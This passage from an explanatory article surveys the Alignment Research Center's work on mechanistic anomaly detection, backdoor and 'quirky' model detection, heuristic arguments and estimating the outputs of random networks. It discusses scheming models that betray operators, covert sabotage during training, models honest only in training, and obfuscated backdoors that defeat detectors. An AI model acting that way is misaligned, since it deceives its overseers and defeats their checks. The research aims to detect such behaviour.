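David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its agenda, was not persuaded that the line between usual and unusual reasons will fall there. He writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that a schemer betrays its operators for its "usual reason", because it always does whatever helps it gain power at that moment. A definition of "usual reason" broad enough to include this would miss the betrayal, while a narrower one may flag every new situation. He adds that the model may already have committed small, invisible acts of sabotage during training.

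Christiano's reply works when the decision to be honest is a separate step that had the same outcome throughout training. Sabotage in training breaks that assumption, because the explanation of the training behaviour then has to include a model that sometimes decided not to be honest. The algorithm could still leave those episodes out if they were rarer than ε, but nobody can be sure how rare undetected episodes are.

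Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, worried that an explanation could be too broad. What looks like object permanence in the network might be a group of circuits that happen to track objects in the trusted cases, and the same circuits might also produce the forecast when the diamond is gone. Christiano answered that a broad explanation does no harm as long as a narrower one covers the trusted cases but not the theft. He wanted a concrete example with no narrower explanation, had failed to find one, and tentatively believed that none existed. Kumar also suspected that this claim was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and he thought these conditions contradicted each other. Christiano granted that nobody could settle the matter confidently without a satisfactory notion of explanation.

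ARC often avoids the argument about what counts as unusual by assuming a trusted slow model and an untrusted fast one. The detector must flag cases where the fast model's answer differs from the slow one's, without taking longer than the fast model does. Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. In his example, the slow model plays chess by searching through every possible continuation, and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but explaining why seems to require matching parts of the network to parts of the search, and he can't imagine doing that.

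### Planted triggers and quirky models

ARC could not yet run its own method, so Christiano suggested problems on which others could try cruder ones. The cleanest is detecting backdoors, which are planted triggers that make a model misbehave while it acts normally on all other inputs. The detector sees an input that contains the trigger and has to recognise it as an attack. Christiano expected this to be "radically easier" than finding out whether a model has a backdoor without seeing such an input. The task gets harder if the defender must commit to a method before the attacker designs the trigger.

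ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a formal notion of such backdoors. Most cryptographers believe that one can obfuscate a program, scrambling it so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, an ARC researcher points out, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to record a network's structure as training creates it.

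The first experiments on language models used an easier problem. In 2023 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, introduced "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. A detector learns only from easy questions with Alice's name and must then pick out the ones with Bob's name among harder questions. The design was flawed because every normal example contained "Alice", so a detector could do well just by checking whether that name was missing.

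In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of a range of tasks, from arithmetic to judging a text's sentiment. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names.

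They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the detectors they tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
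| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Among detectors trained only on trusted examples, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors also given the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94 and 0.79. No detector worked on every model and task. Llama itself accounts for some of its low scores. On the hemisphere task, for instance, it never learned to treat Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still did little better than chance there.

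The detectors also scored about as well on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree as on those where they differ. This is desirable in principle, since the same answer can come from a good rule or a bad one, but it would also happen if the detectors had only learned to recognise the kind of name in the prompt. The larger set of names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the earlier detectors relied partly on the name.

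None of these detectors uses an explanation in ARC's sense. Most measure how far a network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way, are from its activations on trusted examples. A few estimate how much particular components affect the answer, or check whether the answer changes when someone rephrases the question. Their successes and failures are therefore equally weak evidence about whether ARC's proposal would work. They do show how well simple statistics already perform, and a more principled method would have to do better.

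A method from 2026 is a little closer to ARC's aim. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure how far a set of trusted examples can account for a model's output, and treat a failure to account for it as a sign of trouble. On backdoors in image models, their method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for the next best. It also clearly beat other methods on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including deliberately obfuscated models. The result on obfuscated models is encouraging because obfuscation is a known weakness of detectors that rely on activations. Still, the method explains an output by pointing to examples, whereas ARC wants an account of the network's structure.

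### When the unusual reason is a good one

A planted trigger is bad by design, so every correct alarm is useful. But in ordinary use, many unfamiliar events would be harmless. Christiano's example is a vault that no one tried to rob while people were collecting the trusted cases. Later a thief appears, and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag this as readily as it would flag tampering.

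A commenter called Vaniver thought this was the typical important case, giving the example of a new drug for an incurable cancer. The drug can't work "for the normal reason", because there has never been a normal reason for such a drug to work. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason, but need not *stay healthy* for the normal reason. He added that it might be acceptable to catch deceptive models by flagging every unfamiliar situation and having people look at it closely. Eliciting latent knowledge is different, because the method has to give the right verdict in situations nobody has seen before.

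His proposed fix adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. When a thief tampers with the sensors, he has to deal with the camera and the plate separately, so the causal histories of the two readings don't meet at the diamond. The algorithm should therefore look for the earliest point where these histories meet.

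To do this, Christiano adds a condition to the search for a suspicious explanation. On the new input, the explanation must account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading separately, while accounting for as little as possible of their agreement. Such an explanation is easy to find when a thief has tampered with the sensors. It includes the thief's effect on each sensor but omits the link that makes the two effects coincide, so the agreement is left unexplained and the alarm goes off. With an honest defence, finding one should be impossible, because any explanation of the trusted cases needs the link from "the diamond is safe" to the sensors' agreement, and any explanation of the new readings needs the link from the defence to "the diamond is safe". Together these links explain the agreement, so there is no alarm. Christiano thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation,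 but ARC put it aside until it knew more about what explanations are.

Matolcsi describes a related idea, which relies on half-finished tampering looking odd. If half of an honest AI's actions are deleted, the thief may get away with the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone, whereas deleting half of a tampering AI's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. He likes the idea but has several doubts. Trying every subset of the actions would take exponential time, though he expects a cleverer search could get around this. An AI that honestly defends the cameras against a thief would also look guilty, because deleting half of its defence would let the thief tamper with some of them. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

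It is also unclear what to delete when the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the tampering. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation rather than physical actions, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether deleting that fact would make the cameras disagree. He acknowledges that he may have misunderstood the proposal.

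He also expected false alarms to be more common than his colleagues did, perhaps occurring whenever a robber used an unfamiliar type of drill. No one can check this without an algorithm. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) said false alarms were among the objections he took most seriously. A 2026 reply there is apparently by Christiano, since its writer mentions being back at ARC. The writer accepts that when an AI builds another AI to do a job, neither people nor the first AI can be sure that the new one is aligned, and says that ARC's methods offer no guarantee about later systems.

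ARC's recent plans depend less on anomaly detection than the 2022 post did. The ARC researcher who raised the problem of obfuscation lists anomaly detection as optional. He thinks it would solve deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but says he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work.

The two-sensor scheme is an attempt to refer to the diamond itself through its effects. Christiano still considers this the most philosophically tangled part of the project. In 2026 he wrote that ARC is starting with facts about computations, which have precise definitions, and will move on to patterns in what people observe, which are still straightforward to define. The presence of a diamond has no good definition of that kind, and he wrote that his idea of defining it by the regularities it causes is still "far from a complete story".

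## Can heuristic arguments predict what a neural network will do?

An algorithm can detect unusual reasons only if it has an explanation of the usual ones. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a way to build such explanations from heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is a reasoned but unproven estimate of a quantity, which people can revise when they notice new structure. It starts from the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until an argument links them.

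Suppose an AI system fails only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds in 1 run out of 1,000. If the conditions are unrelated, the system fails in 1 run out of a billion. Then someone reads the code and notices that the first two conditions depend on the same setting, so they always occur together. With only two separate conditions, the estimate rises to 1 in a million. Finding one failure just by running the system would take about a billion runs if the first estimate were right.

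The first estimate was a thousand times too low, and nothing in the calculation indicated the error. A random sample has a known margin of error, but the accuracy of a heuristic argument depends on how thorough the search for links was.

Mathematicians accept this risk when they lack a proof. A number near *n* is prime with probability about 1/ln *n*. If *n* and *n* + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *n*)², which implies that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. The two numbers are related, since *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is, but correcting for this and similar links raises the estimate by about a third and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

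### Surprises and coincidences

If no human can read an explanation, ARC needs another way to measure how much it explains. ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* has log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. The total for an explanation is the surprise of its own claims plus the surprise that remains in the behaviour given those claims.

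In the example above, a single observed failure has a surprise of about 30 bits under the first estimate and 20 under the second. If the link had a 1 in 16 chance of existing, including it adds 4 bits to the second figure. The total is then 24, which is lower than 30, so the link is worth including. A far-fetched link that added 15 bits would bring the total to 35, which is worse than no explanation. The measure therefore penalises structure invented to fit the behaviour, which Christiano worried people would produce when interpreting networks by hand. ARC also uses the measure to define full understanding of a network, which requires a total about as low as the number of bits of selection that training applied.

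When a heuristic estimate turns out badly wrong, ARC expects there to be a structural reason. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls this belief the "no coincidence principle", a name he takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For example, someone might expect a search algorithm to solve 1% of random puzzles and find that it solves 99%. Christiano writes that in essentially every such case people have eventually understood what was going on. That record is impressive, but it consists of phenomena that people could study by hand, and they may not be able to study a large network that way.

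ARC has also stated a version precise enough to prove or refute, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a circuit has a property that would be an astronomically unlikely coincidence in a random circuit, some short piece of advice lets a fast checker recognise it. The checker must also reject nearly all random circuits, whatever advice it gets. Extending the conjecture to neural networks requires knowing what a random network would do. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes using networks whose activation functions average to zero, because their outputs are nearly independent of one another.

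### A standard to meet

For several years ARC produced estimates without a benchmark for when they were good enough. It adopted one in 2025, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. A mechanistic estimate predicts a network's average behaviour from its weights. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, such an estimate can always be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

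Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that can achieve this error in about the same time for any setting of the weights, if it is given the right explanation for those weights. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights.

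The argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect this gap after about 10,000 runs. A gap too large to be chance must have a cause that an explanation can describe. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, so their outputs are correlated, or only the first ten bits affect the output, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

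An explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to answer questions drawn at random and averages the error over them. In another version, where the explanation has to be found, a second algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation along the way, using compute proportional to that used for training. If explaining took as much compute as training, the total would double, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

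ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has checked only those 100 inputs. That estimate would be far too low if the network always outputs 1, but ARC believes there would then be a short explanation of why it does. The rule matters for safety because a deceptive model may behave well on every input that anyone tries.

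ARC hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal test. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/*N* with *N* samples, so the sum of these errors grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. If some mechanistic estimator always did slightly better, so that its errors had a finite sum, researchers could ask AI systems to search for estimators with that property. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported that such an estimator does not always exist. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and they verified it in the proof-checking language Lean.

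The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only a tie with sampling, but it leaves the principle dependent on an undefined word. Hilton and colleagues count it as slight evidence against ARC's agenda. They also call the work, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formal problem for them.

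### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's strongest result so far came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that repeatedly multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and apply a fixed function to each number in the result. They drew the weights at random and estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

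Their algorithm tracks how the numbers at each layer are distributed, without running any input through the network. It summarizes each distribution with quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and directly calculates how each matrix multiplication changes them. For the fixed function, it uses a series of polynomials and drops the smaller terms. After the last layer, it takes the mean from the cumulants. The algorithm applies the presumption of independence by treating correlations above a chosen order as absent.

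For a network of width *n* with a fixed number of layers, tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives a squared error that shrinks as 1/*n*ᴷ. When the target error is small enough, the best version of this method is faster than sampling by a factor of *n*. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and tested it on the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

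At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest order tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the unoptimised code was often slower than sampling when measured in seconds.

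The result most relevant to safety is about estimating the probability of rare events, which ARC calls low-probability estimation. Sampling is weakest here because *N* samples provide almost no information about an event much rarer than 1 in *N*. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of each network so that its average output was the probability of crossing a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. It outperformed every other method they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

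They also used the estimates for training, by teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network stops being random as soon as it starts to learn. In a trained network, a few high-order correlations can matter a great deal, and the algorithm would drop them. ARC likens the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each step of training, and ARC expects that to be much harder.

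### Sampling strikes back

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to the public in late May 2026. Entrants could use any method, but in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC strongly predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely. In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, an entry's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, with no further reward for using less than half the budget.

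The warm-up networks were 256 wide and 8 layers deep. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods at that depth tended to be variations of sampling.

jamesrahenry (2026), a participant, surveyed the published entries with the help of a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. Many of the strong entries ran evenly spread inputs through the network instead of random ones, and skipped neurons that rarely fired. In one team's tests, plain random sampling had more than twice the error of an evenly spread set. The same team reduced the error by a further 17.6% by using an analytical estimate of the ninth layer to correct the samples, so sampling and analytical estimation can complement each other.

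That team also entered an estimator built on ARC's cumulant method, with some coefficients fitted to public networks. It cut the error of ARC's third-order version by 77% but still had about eight times the error of the evenly spread samples. However, the figures in the census imply that plain sampling would need roughly a hundred times as many operations to reach the same error as this estimator. Sampling won because the contest allowed several hundred times more computation than the estimator could use.

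This counts against ARC's prediction about which algorithms would do best, at least for narrow, deep networks and the methods people have found so far. It doesn't contradict ARC's theorem, which holds the depth fixed and lets the width grow. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive, so a good result for those methods there would be weaker evidence that they win in general.

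### What happens after training

There is less evidence on trained networks, and it is less favourable. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, described one set of experiments in which his team estimated the chance of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Methods that examined the models' internals did better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that bias.

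In 2025 ARC also reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. The explanation is a set of tables that a second algorithm could learn during training, but ARC had not yet found an efficient way to add up the resulting series. Apart from this, its successes are with random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several of these, including the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. Even among AlgZoo's tiny trained networks, ARC has good estimates only for the smallest.

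### The plan and its odds

Christiano returned to ARC with a three-step plan. Researchers would find explanations for how a powerful network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new conditions, and then train the network against any bad behavior they predicted. For example, if a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, a good explanation of its accuracy should predict that it will become less accurate after deployment, so researchers could detect the problem before the model lies.

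It is hard to account for the inputs a deployed model will receive, because nobody can deduce from first principles how often people will ask for help with homework. In a June 2026 essay published by ARC, ARC researcher Michael Winer proposes learning such facts from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. His reason is that training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. ARC has spent very little time on the details of this proposal.

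In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano presents the plan as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%. The plan depends on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks is very likely, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, which he thinks is less than 50% likely, is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it. He supports the second by arguing that mathematicians found many phenomena by hand and could explain them by hand, so if gradient descent finds more complex ones, it may be able to find their explanations too.

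He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the overall risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the middle of 2027.

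Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, is sceptical that ARC will find the explanations it needs. The second bet is the easier one to doubt. Gradient descent can improve a network without anybody knowing why a change to the weights helps. An algorithm that explains the network has to find the reason for every such change that matters, using a similar amount of computation. The history of mathematics is discouraging here, because people have often spotted a pattern quickly and needed centuries to explain it.

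Winer points out that Matolcsi wrote before much of the current agenda existed. The newer work has made the goal more precise and produced the results on random networks, but it has not yet answered this objection. Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

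Hilton replied to Matolcsi that a formal framework for explanations would be useful even if the full plan fails. Interpretability researchers lack an agreed test of when they have understood a network, and comparing estimates with sampling gives them one they can run today. That would be a real contribution, though much smaller than the one Christiano is hoping for, because researchers would still have to work out how the network functions.
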